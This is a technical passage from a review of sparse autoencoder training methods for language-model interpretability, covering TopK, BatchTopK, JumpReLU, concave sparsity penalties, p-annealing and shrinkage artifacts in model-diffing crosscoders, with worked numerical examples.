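The Qwen3 SAEs of He and colleagues followed in June 2026. Smaller projects have adopted JumpReLU for particular kinds of text or model. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on medical text and compared them with Gemma Scope. *Breaking the Block* (2025) trained both L1 and JumpReLU SAEs on instruction-tuned language models.

A JumpReLU autoencoder can still have biased activation strengths, because the name describes only the activation function. ProLU combines nearly the same function with an L1 penalty, and some JumpReLU dictionaries use a tanh penalty, which still rises with the activation before it flattens. Other loss terms can be added without causing shrinkage. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses an extra term to revive dead latents, but it applies only to latents that have stopped activating, so it doesn't lower the activations of the others.

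The main reason to expect no shrinkage in dictionaries trained with an L0 penalty is that the penalty doesn't depend on the size of the activations. *Jumping Ahead* reports reconstruction error but not γ. Gated SAEs compute the same function and had γ close to 1, but this is only indirect support because they learned their thresholds in a different way. Anyone who relies on the activation strengths in a released dictionary can check them with γ and support-frozen refinement.

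## TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders

The encoder of a TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on every input and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose the number of active latents (the L0) directly. TopK SAEs therefore don't need a sparsity penalty, whereas JumpReLU SAEs still have one, and researchers have to tune its coefficient to get the L0 they want. Makhzani and Frey proposed the method for images in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and Gao and colleagues adapted it to language models.

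### How TopK works

A TopK SAE processes each input as follows:

1. Subtract the offset from the input, then take the dot product of the result with each latent's encoder row. These readings are the *pre-activations*.
2. Keep the k largest pre-activations as activations and set all the others to zero.
3. Reconstruct the input from these activations with the usual decoder.

Training minimizes the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖², with no sparsity penalty. For the earlier example of perpendicular features with strengths 10 and 2, the loss with k = 2 is (10 − f₁)² + (2 − f₂)². It is lowest when the activations are exactly 10 and 2, because there is no penalty that shrinking them would reduce.

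When latents overlap, the activations are still unbiased on average. Gradients pass only through the k latents the encoder kept, with that selection held fixed. A latent's encoder weights therefore stop changing only when rescaling its activations can't reduce the error. This makes γ equal to 1 once the offset has converged, as with Gated SAEs.

TopK acts as a hard threshold with a different cut-off for each input. With k = 2, a feature of strength 2 keeps its full activation if the only other feature has strength 1, but is set to zero if two stronger features are present. A feature can therefore be present when its latent is zero, and ablating the latent on such an input would do nothing.

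### Why strengths can still be wrong

Suppose each encoder row equals its latent's decoder direction, as in Makhzani and Frey's version. If D contains the decoder directions and **g** the true strengths, the pre-activations are

Dᵀx = **g** + (DᵀD − I)**g**,

where I is the identity matrix. The second term is interference from overlapping latents. For two latents with a cosine of 0.5 and true strengths of 10 and 2, the readings are 11 and 7.

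Makhzani and Frey derive their method from an iterative algorithm that chooses the k largest readings, then finds the strengths of those latents by least squares. In this example, the least-squares step would recover 10 and 2. That step is too slow to repeat throughout training, so their autoencoder takes a gradient step on the weights instead. Support-frozen refinement restores the least-squares step, which is why it improves TopK SAEs without raising their activations on average.

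Training the encoder separately from the decoder can reduce this interference but, as O'Neill and colleagues proved, can't remove all of it.

Interference can also lead TopK to choose the wrong latents. Makhzani and Frey prove that the k largest readings belong to the right latents if

kμ ≤ g_min / (2g_max),

where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions, and g_min and g_max are the smallest and largest strengths present. For 32 features of equal strength, μ could be at most about 0.016. But among any 32,768 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of 0.036 or more. The guarantee therefore covers at most 14 active latents in an SAE of that size. It is a worst-case guarantee, so selection may work well beyond that.

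More powerful encoders have had mixed results. O'Neill and colleagues found that encoders with an extra hidden layer could give more interpretable latents on GPT-2. *SynthSAEBench* tested encoders that use matching pursuit, a relative of gradient pursuit, on synthetic data. As the overlap between features increased, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, because they had learned to exploit the overlap to improve their reconstructions.

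### Reconstruction at the same sparsity

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, ProLU and Gated SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tuning the learning rate and L1 coefficient for each of the other three. With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed its inputs better than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and about as well as Gated. At an L0 of 128, its advantage over ReLU grew with the number of latents.

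With 131,072 latents, TopK also raised the language model's prediction loss less than the other methods did at the same L0. The increase was smaller even at equal squared error, so the part of the input that TopK failed to reconstruct seems to have mattered less for the model's predictions.

Gated SAEs also have unbiased activation strengths, so shrinkage can't explain why TopK did better on prediction loss. Dead latents don't explain it either, because the other SAEs had about as few as TopK or fewer. One version of ProLU always ended up with an L0 below 25, however weak its penalty, so we can learn little about that version from the comparison at an L0 of 128. The GPT-4 results were in the same direction, though Gao and colleagues were less confident in those runs.

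They also generated short text patterns to explain latents and tested how well these predicted when each latent was active. The patterns captured over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK as for ReLU, with only slightly more false predictions. TopK latents therefore seem to have fewer spurious weak activations.

### Latents that never win

A latent that is never among the k largest gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can't improve enough to be chosen. Makhzani and Frey noticed this on images of handwritten digits. Early in training, a few units came to represent groups of images. Later training reinforced those units, and the rest stayed dead. To fix this, they started with k = 100, so that every unit could be trained, and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

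Gao and colleagues start each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction and add an *auxiliary loss*, called AuxK:

1. Mark a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in the last 10 million tokens.
2. Take the error term, e = x − x̂.
3. Reconstruct e using only the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations, and call the result ê.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖²/32 to the loss.

The dead latents learn to represent what the live ones miss, until their pre-activations are large enough to rank among the top k. This adds about 10% to the compute required.

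AuxK works less well when k is small. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used it to train SAEs on a weather-forecasting model, with k between 16 and 256. The sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially when they had many latents, and some never revived all of them.

### Changing k after training

A TopK SAE works best near the k it was trained with. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, the reconstruction error fell slightly at first and then rose substantially. This is probably because training doesn't constrain the pre-activations just below the cut-off. Some may be sizeable without helping the reconstruction, and a larger k includes them.

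Their solution, *Multi-TopK*, trains with two values of k at once. If L(k) is the squared error with k active latents, one version of the loss is

L(k) + L(4k)/8.

An SAE trained this way with k = 32 also learns to reconstruct inputs with 128 latents. It works well over the whole range of k, but slightly less well than ordinary TopK at k = 32.

### Choosing latents across a batch

Some inputs are more complicated than others, so using the same k for all of them wastes latents on simple inputs and leaves too few for complex ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to fix only the average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, do this by pooling the pre-activations from a batch of n inputs and keeping the n × k largest. For example, with two inputs and k = 2:

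| Input | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 1, 0.5 | 9, 1 | 9 |
| B | 8, 7, 6 | 8, 7 | 8, 7, 6 |

Both methods use four latents. If the latents are perpendicular and the readings are correct, TopK has a total squared error of 36.25, mostly because it drops the 6, while BatchTopK has an error of 1.25.

*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of λ, the penalty for each active latent. TopK in effect uses a separate λ for each input, while BatchTopK uses one λ for the whole batch.

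After training, an input's activations shouldn't depend on which other inputs are in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest positive activation that BatchTopK keeps in each of many batches, and average these values to get a threshold θ. (The batch above would contribute 6 to the average.) The SAE then uses θ as a fixed cut-off.

This makes the finished SAE a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold shared by all latents, whereas a standard JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this procedure for all its SAEs. Researchers have also used BatchTopK in crosscoders, which represent two models with a shared set of latents.

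An ordinary TopK SAE doesn't convert to a fixed threshold as easily. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold matched TopK only when the resulting L0 was below the training k. With Multi-TopK, the fixed threshold and TopK gave nearly the same results across the full range of L0.

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with k set to 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK generally reconstructed better than TopK and degraded the model's predictions less. It activated a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Many of the inputs with very few active latents were beginning-of-text tokens, which carry little information.

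On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK also beat JumpReLU at every sparsity level. On Gemma, it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every level, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at k = 16. These experiments didn't test whether the latents were interpretable. On the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*, BatchTopK and JumpReLU detected the true features almost equally well.

### Unbiased strengths for the wrong features

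Even when an SAE's latents have the best possible strengths, they can represent mixtures of features. Suppose a feature of strength 1 is present on some inputs, and a second, perpendicular feature of strength 1 is also present on 20% of them. The SAE has only one latent for both. If the latent points along the first feature, the average squared error on these inputs is 0.20. Tilting it 13 degrees towards the second feature reduces the error to 0.15.

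The tilted latent activates at 0.97 when only the first feature is present and at 1.20 when both are. These are the best activations for that direction, so γ is 1 and refinement would change nothing. But steering with the latent would also add the second feature, at about 0.24 times the strength of the first.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained a one-latent SAE on data like this and found a ratio of about a quarter. They call the effect feature hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction error in SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b, the effect weakened as the number of latents grew but was still present with 65,536 latents.

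BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more than L1 SAEs. Chanin and colleagues suggest that an L1 penalty discourages some mixing, because a latent that includes part of a second feature can also activate when that feature occurs alone. In their toy data, a strong enough penalty prevented mixing when the features were weakly correlated, but it didn't help when the second feature occurred only with the first or when the two tended not to occur together. Removing the L1 penalty may therefore make some latent directions worse, even though it fixes the activation strengths.

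### When k is too small

Even with enough latents, an SAE can mix features if k is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* tested this on toy data with five perpendicular features, of which two were present on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away, and four of its latents picked up part of the fifth feature, which was correlated with the other four features.

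In a larger version with 50 features, an average of 11 were present. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct features had an error of 4.88. Comparing reconstruction errors at the same L0 would therefore rank the wrong SAE higher. The comparisons above mostly rank methods this way, which is a reason for caution about them.

Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to the correct value of 11 during training worked, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. This supports Makhzani and Frey's practice of starting with a large k, as long as the final value isn't too small.

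Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* estimates it from the average absolute cosine between decoder directions, which should rise when latents mix the same features. In BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents also predicted known properties of text best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough because the average cosine can be nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and both models tested are small.

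JumpReLU did better than BatchTopK on the prediction tasks when L0 was high. The researchers suspect this is because JumpReLU can give each latent its own threshold, while BatchTopK's single threshold may be too low for some latents and too high for others.

Setting the correct L0 may not be enough to recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with an average of 20 active features and set the target L0 to 20. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. TopK recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. When some were more common than others, all the methods found only the most common ones, though TopK still did best. These results are hard to reconcile with the success of BatchTopK in *Sparse but Wrong*, and the two sets of synthetic data differ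 in too many ways to identify the cause of the discrepancy.

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) say they used TopK to study a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model because it avoids shrinkage. They rank latents by the sum of their activations over many tokens, then suppress the top three to see how the model's reasoning changes. An L1 penalty would have distorted this ranking, because it shrinks weak activations by a larger proportion than strong ones.

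Cheng and colleagues say that TopK allows the SAE to learn precise feature strengths. This is an overstatement, because interference can still make individual strengths wrong. They also lower k from 200 to 20 early in training. If the best L0 for their model is near the 200 estimated for the two smaller models, some of their latents probably represent mixtures of features, and suppressing such a latent would affect several features at once.

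## Penalties that weaken as activations grow

JumpReLU and TopK remove shrinkage by changing the encoder. Another option is to keep the ordinary ReLU encoder and change only the shape of the penalty. A penalty λp(a) lowers an activation a by λp′(a)/2, so a penalty that rises near zero and then levels off should switch off weak latents while barely lowering strong ones. The SCAD and MCP penalties used in statistics have this shape. SAE researchers have mostly tried simpler curves, such as the square root and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises almost linearly from 0 and levels off at 1.

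### The bias under each penalty

The table shows the bias for a single latent with λ = 2, which makes the bias equal to the slope of the penalty:

| Penalty | Slope | Bias at activation 0.1 | Bias at 1 | Bias at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (L1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| √a | 1/(2√a) | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| a^0.2 | 0.2/a^0.8 | 1.26 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| log(1 + a) | 1/(1 + a) | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| tanh(a) | 1 − tanh²(a) | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

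Under an L1 penalty, features of strength 10 and 2 get activations of 9 and 1. The activations are 9.84 and 1.61 under a square-root penalty, 9.91 and 1.62 under a logarithmic one, 9.97 and 1.88 under a power of 0.2, and 10.00 and 1.92 under tanh. The weak feature still loses a larger share of its strength than the strong one. The square root, for example, lowers the strong feature by 1.6% and the weak one by 20%.

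However, the same λ doesn't give the same sparsity with every penalty. In this calculation, L1, the logarithm and tanh all set the activation to zero for features weaker than 1, but the square root does so for anything weaker than 1.5. At exactly 1.5, activations of 0 and 1 both give a loss of 2.25, so the best activation jumps from 0 to 1 as the feature passes that strength. The activation of a feature just above this threshold is therefore still a third too low.

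The effect of a tanh penalty also depends on the scale of the inputs. If every input were ten times smaller, features of strength 10 and 2 would become 1 and 0.2. The slope of tanh(a) at 0.2 is 0.96, so the penalty would shrink the weaker feature almost as much as L1 does. A power penalty keeps its shape when the scale changes, so only λ needs to change. Tanh and the logarithm also need a second setting that determines where they flatten, and its best value depends on the typical size of the activations.

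### Better reconstruction and more frequent latents

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from the AI company behind *Towards Monosemanticity*, describes an early test of a tanh penalty. The researchers suspected that shrinkage was one reason why their SAEs recovered less of the language model's performance than they had hoped. They replaced the L1 penalty with

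(A/B) tanh(Ba),

which has a slope of A at zero, like an L1 penalty with that coefficient, and flattens once a is well above 1/B.

The new SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to latents that activated very frequently. There were many more of these than with L1, and the most frequent were active on over 10% of tokens. Changing A, B and parts of the architecture didn't fix the problem, so they set the method aside.

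Frequent latents may appear with the tanh penalty because it lacks L1's pressure on strong activations, which may also explain them in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. Anthropic considered this explanation but found a problem with its simplest version. If frequent latents survived only because the penalty's total downward pressure on them was too weak, a large enough tanh penalty should have eliminated them, but it didn't.

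Penalizing square roots had a similar effect on reconstruction. In *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) penalized the square roots of the activations in SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and removed the lowest activations. Together, the two changes lowered squared error with fewer active latents.

The second change was a response to weak activations that made little sense. Riggs and Brinkmann describe a latent that responded mostly to apostrophes when strongly active but to many unrelated tokens when weakly active. On an input with 20 active latents, roughly the top five were reasonably clear, and the rest were progressively less clear. A square-root penalty also acts most strongly on weak activations, because its slope is steepest near zero. Removing these activations by hand and penalizing them more heavily may therefore have much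 the same effect, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from less shrinkage.

*Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a cleaner comparison. It describes SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with two penalties, a smooth approximation to the L0 count and a term related to how often latents activate. Replacing only the smooth count with L1 gave a similar squared error with about twice as many active latents. Frequent latents appeared here too. Nine were active on more than 10% of tokens, and the author thought some of them probably responded to several unrelated things.

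Rajamanoharan mentions in a LessWrong comment that the Gated SAE team had also tried a different sparsity penalty on ordinary SAEs. The penalty reduced shrinkage and raised loss recovered at low L0, but the team didn't test whether the latents were interpretable. They moved on because Gated SAEs looked even better.

By June 2024, Anthropic had attributed the gains from several new training methods mainly to less shrinkage. In the rescale-and-shift control for Gated SAEs, correcting the strengths of an L1 SAE improved it only slightly, which is evidence against that explanation. A flatter penalty may help more than that control did, because it acts throughout training and can also change which latents are active and what directions they learn.

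### Latents that can't grow

A concave penalty can trap a latent at zero. Suppose a feature has strength 2 and the penalty is 2√a, where a is the latent's activation. The best activation is 1.61, but if the activation starts below about 0.07, the penalty pushes it down harder than the reconstruction error pushes it up, and gradient descent reduces it to zero. With an L1 penalty and λ = 2, the activation would reach its best value of 1 from any starting point.

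This matters most early in training, when latents point in nearly random directions. For a latent with a cosine of 0.2 to a feature of strength 10, the most useful activation is only 2. If the penalty switches the latent off on every input before its direction improves, the ReLU passes back no gradient and the latent is dead.

The square root penalty also has a very steep slope near zero. At an activation of 0.0001, its slope is 50, compared with 1 for L1. A slight change in a barely active latent can therefore affect the loss far more than the same change in a strongly active one.

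Latents with similar directions cause another difficulty. If two latents point the same way and their feature has strength 4, the L1 penalty is 4 whether their activations are 4 and 0 or 2 and 2. The square-root penalty is 2 for the first split and 2.83 for the second, so it favours using one latent. This is good for sparsity, but the latent that happens to be more active early in training will tend to represent the feature, even if the other could have developed into a better match.

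### Lowering the exponent during training

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) reported in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that SAEs trained with a low power from the start were more likely to get stuck in local optima. Their solution, *p-annealing*, starts with L1 and gradually changes the penalty.

The penalty is λ times the sum of a^q over the latents. The exponent, which the paper calls p, changes as follows:

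1. For the first 10,000 training steps, q stays at 1, so the penalty is L1.
2. From then on, q falls in a straight line and reaches 0.2 at the end of training.
3. Each time q changes, the method adjusts λ so that the total penalty on recent batches stays the same.

With 300 million tokens in batches of 8,192, training takes about 36,600 steps, and the L1 phase lasts for a little over a quarter of them. Most latents should already point in a useful direction by the time the penalty curve steepens near zero.

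The third step is necessary because changing the exponent also changes the size of the penalty. Lowering q from 1 to 0.2 reduces the penalty on an activation of 9 from 9 to 1.55 but raises it on an activation of 0.01 from 0.01 to 0.40. Karvonen and colleagues found that with a constant λ, the penalty was far too weak at the start, and the results were worse than with a low exponent throughout. The weak initial penalty suggests that most activations in their SAEs were below 1.

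With activations of 9 and 1 and λ = 2, the L1 penalty is 20. If annealing lowers q to 0.2 and the activations stay the same, λ has to rise to 7.84 to keep the penalty at 20. The bias is then 0.14 for the strong latent and 0.78 for the weak one, compared with 1 for each under L1. Activations below about 0.74 are pushed down more strongly than under L1.

The relative reconstruction bias, γ, improves in a predictable way. An activation's bias multiplied by the activation itself is λqa^q/2, or q/2 times the penalty on that latent. The earlier formula for γ therefore becomes

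γ = E‖x̂‖² / (E‖x̂‖² + qS/2),

where S is the average total penalty and both the input and its reconstruction exclude the decoder's offset. In the example, γ is 82/92 = 0.89 at q = 1 and 82/84 = 0.98 at q = 0.2. Annealing cuts the second term to a fifth without removing it. Karvonen and colleagues minimize the length of the error term instead of its square, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but the factor of q appears in the same way.

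They tested the method on two small language models with 512-dimensional activations, one trained on chess games and the other on Othello games. Board games let them check latents against known facts, such as whether there is a knight on f3. For each fact, they found the latent that best predicted it and calculated its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. The average of these scores is the SAE's *coverage*.

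SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently did better than L1 SAEs on coverage and on the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered. Their coverage was comparable to that of Gated SAEs, which need more compute, although Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss in some chess comparisons. The best SAEs reached coverage of only 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello, while linear classifiers trained directly on the facts scored 0.98 and 0.99.

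A latent counts as on in the coverage metric when its activation exceeds some fraction of its own maximum, so halving all of its activations would not change the score. The improvement in coverage must therefore come largely from better directions or a better choice of active latents, rather than from more accurate activation strengths.

For the strengths themselves, Karvonen and colleagues measured γ and found that p-annealing and Gated SAEs improved it by similar amounts over L1:

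| Game | Reported γ | p-annealing and Gated compared |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0.98 | similar, both better than L1 |
| Othello | about 0.80 | similar, both better than L1 |

The paper's text gives one value per game rather than per method, and suggests that the difference between the games may come from the models or the data. The Othello value of 0.80 is puzzling if it applies to Gated SAEs, because a fully trained Gated SAE should have a γ of 1 whatever the data. Either the Othello SAEs hadn't finished training, or the value describes a range that includes the L1 SAEs. With p-annealing, some shrinkage should remain because q stops at 0.2.

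The method also works with a Gated SAE, where the power penalty replaces the L1 penalty on the gate values. A Gated SAE's activation strengths don't depend directly on that penalty, so any benefit would have to come from the choice of active latents.

### Tanh in Anthropic's later dictionaries

Although Anthropic had set tanh aside in 2024, it later returned to it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a recipe that combines the tanh penalty with a JumpReLU encoder. Apart from a small extra term, the loss is

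‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ tanh(4f_i(x)‖d_i‖),

with λ between about 10 and 20. The decoder directions d_i can have any length during training, and the penalty takes that length into account. Afterwards, the researchers rescale every direction to length 1, so f_i‖d_i‖ becomes the latent's activation. They also scale the inputs so that their average length is √n, where n is the number of entries. This is meant to give λ the same meaning for language models of different sizes, and it should also help to keep the flattening point in a suitable place.

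With λ = 20, the bias at activation a is 40(1 − tanh²(4a)):

| Activation | Bias |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 |

The penalty strongly shrinks activations below about 1 but barely shrinks stronger ones. For perpendicular latents, even those small activations shouldn't occur. Activating a latent adds a penalty of almost 20, so it is worthwhile only if it removes at least that much squared error, which requires a feature strength of about 4.5. At that strength the bias is almost zero, and the rule is close to a hard threshold. If n is 4,096, the average input has length 64, and the cut-off is 7% of that.

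Because real latents overlap and real encoders make mistakes, some activations could still fall in the range where the penalty lowers them. The JumpReLU threshold will set many of these to zero, so the main risk with this recipe is losing weak features entirely, more than underestimating strong ones.

Such a steep penalty should be especially prone to trapping latents at zero. In the one-latent calculation for a feature of strength 10, a latent whose activation starts below about 0.33 is pushed to zero, although its best activation is 10. The recipe starts with λ at zero and raises it linearly throughout training. It also sets the initial encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on every input. Anthropic considers this starting point important for avoiding dead latents.

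The extra term in the loss also targets dead latents by applying a small penalty to inactive latents, which gives them a gradient they wouldn't otherwise have. The term is zero for any latent above its threshold, so it doesn't directly change the strengths of active latents.

In the original JumpReLU method, the penalty trains only the thresholds, but Anthropic's recipe lets the gradients reach all the parameters. The penalty can therefore change the encoder's weights, and only the flatness of tanh at large inputs keeps it from shrinking strong activations.

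*Anthropic’s JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong post by outside researchers, reports that the method solved the training problems they associated with Google DeepMind's original version. Changing the coefficient changed L0 as expected, training didn't need a huge number of tokens, and the method worked even on toy models. The post compares the experience to training an ordinary L1 SAE.

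Ameisen and colleagues used the same kind of penalty for the cross-layer transcoders behind their attribution graphs. Each latent contributes to the outputs of several layers, so the penalty multiplies its activation by the combined length of all its decoder vectors. The bias then depends on the total size of the latent's contribution. A latent with a large contribution should keep nearly its full activation, and its outgoing edges in the graph should have nearly the right weight. A latent with a small contribution, if it stays active, could still have outgoing edges that are much too weak.

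### Penalizing each latent differently

In all the methods so far, every latent faces the same curve. The SAE version of the adaptive Lasso from Chaudhry and colleagues, called the *adaptive elastic net* SAE, instead gives each latent its own L1 weight. Its loss is

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ w_i f_i(x) + λ₂‖f(x)‖²,

where w_i is the latent's weight. The last term penalizes the squares of the activations. It makes the solution more stable when latents nearly coincide, because splitting a strength of 4 equally between two identical latents costs 2² + 2² = 8, while giving it all to one costs 16.

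Each latent's weight comes from a running average of its activation over all inputs, including those where the activation is zero. The method takes the mean of the running averages for the top 5% of latents, divides it by the latent's own average, and raises the result to a power, such as ½. Latents with higher averages therefore get smaller weights, within limits of 0.01 and 10.

This favours latents that contribute often, which are not necessarily the strong ones. If the reference is 0.1, a latent with an activation of 1 on 10% of inputs has an average of 0.1 and a weight of 1. A latent with an activation of 10 on 0.1% of inputs has an average of 0.01 and a weight of 3.2, so it loses about three times as much even though it is ten times as strong when active.

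The L1 penalty doesn't weaken much. A latent whose average activation equals the reference still has a penalty weight of 1, as in an ordinary L1 SAE. With a power of ½, a latent would need an average activation 10,000 times the reference to reach the lower limit of 0.01. The proof that L1 shrinkage disappears uses an idealized version in which the penalty on every genuine latent becomes negligible as training continues.

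Even in that version, the squared penalty remains. For one latent, the best activation is

a = (g − λ₁w)/(1 + 2λ₂),

or zero if g is below λ₁w. If the L1 part vanishes, the activation is g/(1 + 2λ₂), the same proportional loss as in ridge regression. The theorem compares the SAE with an ideal solution that includes the squared penalty, so it doesn't count this loss as shrinkage.

The size of this effect depends on whether the training code sums or averages the error over the entries of the vector. The loss as written uses the sum. With λ₂ = 0.0001, the value that Chaudhry and colleagues carried over from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, it lowers activations by only 0.02%. However, the reported errors are averages. If the training loss also averages, the divisor becomes 1 + 2nλ₂, where n is the number of entries, and activations would be 9% too low on Pythia (n = 512) and 45% too low on Llama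 (n = 4,096).

Judging by the L1 results, the loss probably uses an average. With the loss as written, the largest L1 coefficient in the Pythia experiments would subtract only 0.05 from each activation, on inputs with a norm of about 23. That seems far too little to cut the number of active latents to about 22, as one of the L1 SAEs did. If the loss does use an average, keeping λ₂ fixed when moving to a larger model makes the proportional shrinkage much worse.

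The measurements also suggest that some shrinkage remains. At an L0 of about 128 on Pythia-70M, the results were:

| SAE | Norm ratio | Variance explained | Rough estimate of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.954 | 90.4% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive elastic net | 0.876 | 85.4% | 0.95 |

The paper doesn't report γ, so the last column estimates it as 2r²/(r² + v), where r is the norm ratio and v is the share of variance explained. The estimates are rough because the paper's norm ratio sums the absolute values of the entries instead of their squares, and because variance leaves out the average input. Still, the TopK ratio is about what an SAE without shrinkage should have, while the adaptive elastic net's reconstructions seem to be about 5% too short. The data don't show how much of this shrinkage comes from each penalty.

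The paper describes the penalty weights inconsistently. Its formula gives frequently active latents a smaller penalty, but according to its discussion of the Pythia results, they receive a larger one, which stops them from dominating. If the second description were correct, the method would shrink those latents more than an ordinary L1 penalty does.

The method's main benefit is that it left fewer latents dead in most of the comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B, at an L0 of about 128, 39% of its latents were dead, compared with 80% for TopK. But it explained only 47% of the variance, while TopK explained 66%. The TopK SAEs were trained without the auxiliary loss that normally revives dead latents, so the comparison doesn't show that the new method would beat TopK as researchers usually train it. Chaudhry and colleagues left tests of interpretability for future work.

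In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues control sparsity without a penalty by adjusting each latent's encoder bias during training to set how often it activates. They prove that, under certain conditions, a simplified version recovers every feature in data that fit their statistical model. On language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they report that the practical version matched the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and learned more consistent features across training runs than TopK. Controlling sparsity through the bias removes the direct pressure on activation size, but negative biases can still distort activation strengths if the encoder uses an ordinary ReLU.

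## Shrinkage in crosscoders that compare two models

Developers usually make a chat model by taking a base model, which only continues text, and training it further on conversations. To find out which concepts this fine-tuning adds, researchers can use a *crosscoder*, an SAE trained on both models at once. Some of its latents seem to contribute to only one model. But if the crosscoder has an L1 penalty, shrinkage can make a latent look exclusive to the chat model even though its concept is present in both.

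### One activation, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For each input, the encoder reads the activation vectors of both models at the same layer and computes a single activation f_j for each latent. Each latent has two decoder directions, one per model, so the reconstructions are

x̂_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

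x̂_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat.

The loss is the sum of the two squared errors plus the penalty

λ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖).

Training leaves the lengths of the decoder directions free, because researchers compare them to see how much each model uses a latent. The usual measure is the relative norm difference,

Δ = ½(1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

It is 0.5 if the two directions are equally long and 1 if the base direction has length zero, in which case the latent adds nothing to the base reconstruction.

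Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell clearly into one large shared group and two model-specific groups of between four and five thousand latents each. They interpreted the model-specific latents as features learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, but they called the results very preliminary, and most of these latents weren't immediately interpretable.

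### How a base contribution disappears

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can produce false chat-only latents. The paper calls the first *Complete Shrinkage*.

Take one latent whose directions already match its feature in both models. Let the true strengths be g_chat and g_base, and let u and v be the latent's contributions to the two reconstructions (its activation times each decoder length). The loss is

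(g_chat − u)² + (g_base − v)² + λ(u + v).

The two contributions don't affect each other, so the soft threshold applies to each separately. A base contribution below λ/2 goes to zero, even if the same latent is strongly active for the chat model. With λ = 2:

| True strength, chat | True strength, base | Contributions under L1 | True Δ | Δ under L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
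| 3 | 1.2 | 2 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2 and 0 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Minder and colleagues count latents with Δ of at least 0.9 as chat-only, so the second latent is also misclassified, even though its base contribution isn't quite zero.

The penalty can remove a base model's contribution that is strong on only some inputs. A decoder direction has one length for all inputs, so the result depends on the feature's average strength in the base model. Suppose the latent has the same activation whenever it is active, and the base model represents the feature at strength 4 on a fifth of those inputs and not at all on the rest. The average is 0.8, which is below λ/2, so the penalty removes the contribution.

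The penalty distorts the ratio between the two models' contributions because it adds the lengths of their directions separately. If it used the length of both directions joined into one vector, it would multiply both contributions by the same factor. Strengths of 3 and 0.9 would become 2.04 and 0.61, which preserves their ratio. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this version doesn't produce exclusive latents. Separate penalties help a crosscoder sort its latents into groups, but they also cause it to put some in the wrong group.

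### The same concept in two latents

In the second fault, *Latent Decoupling*, a latent looks chat-only because other latents represent its concept in the base model. This can happen even when the base contribution isn't weak.

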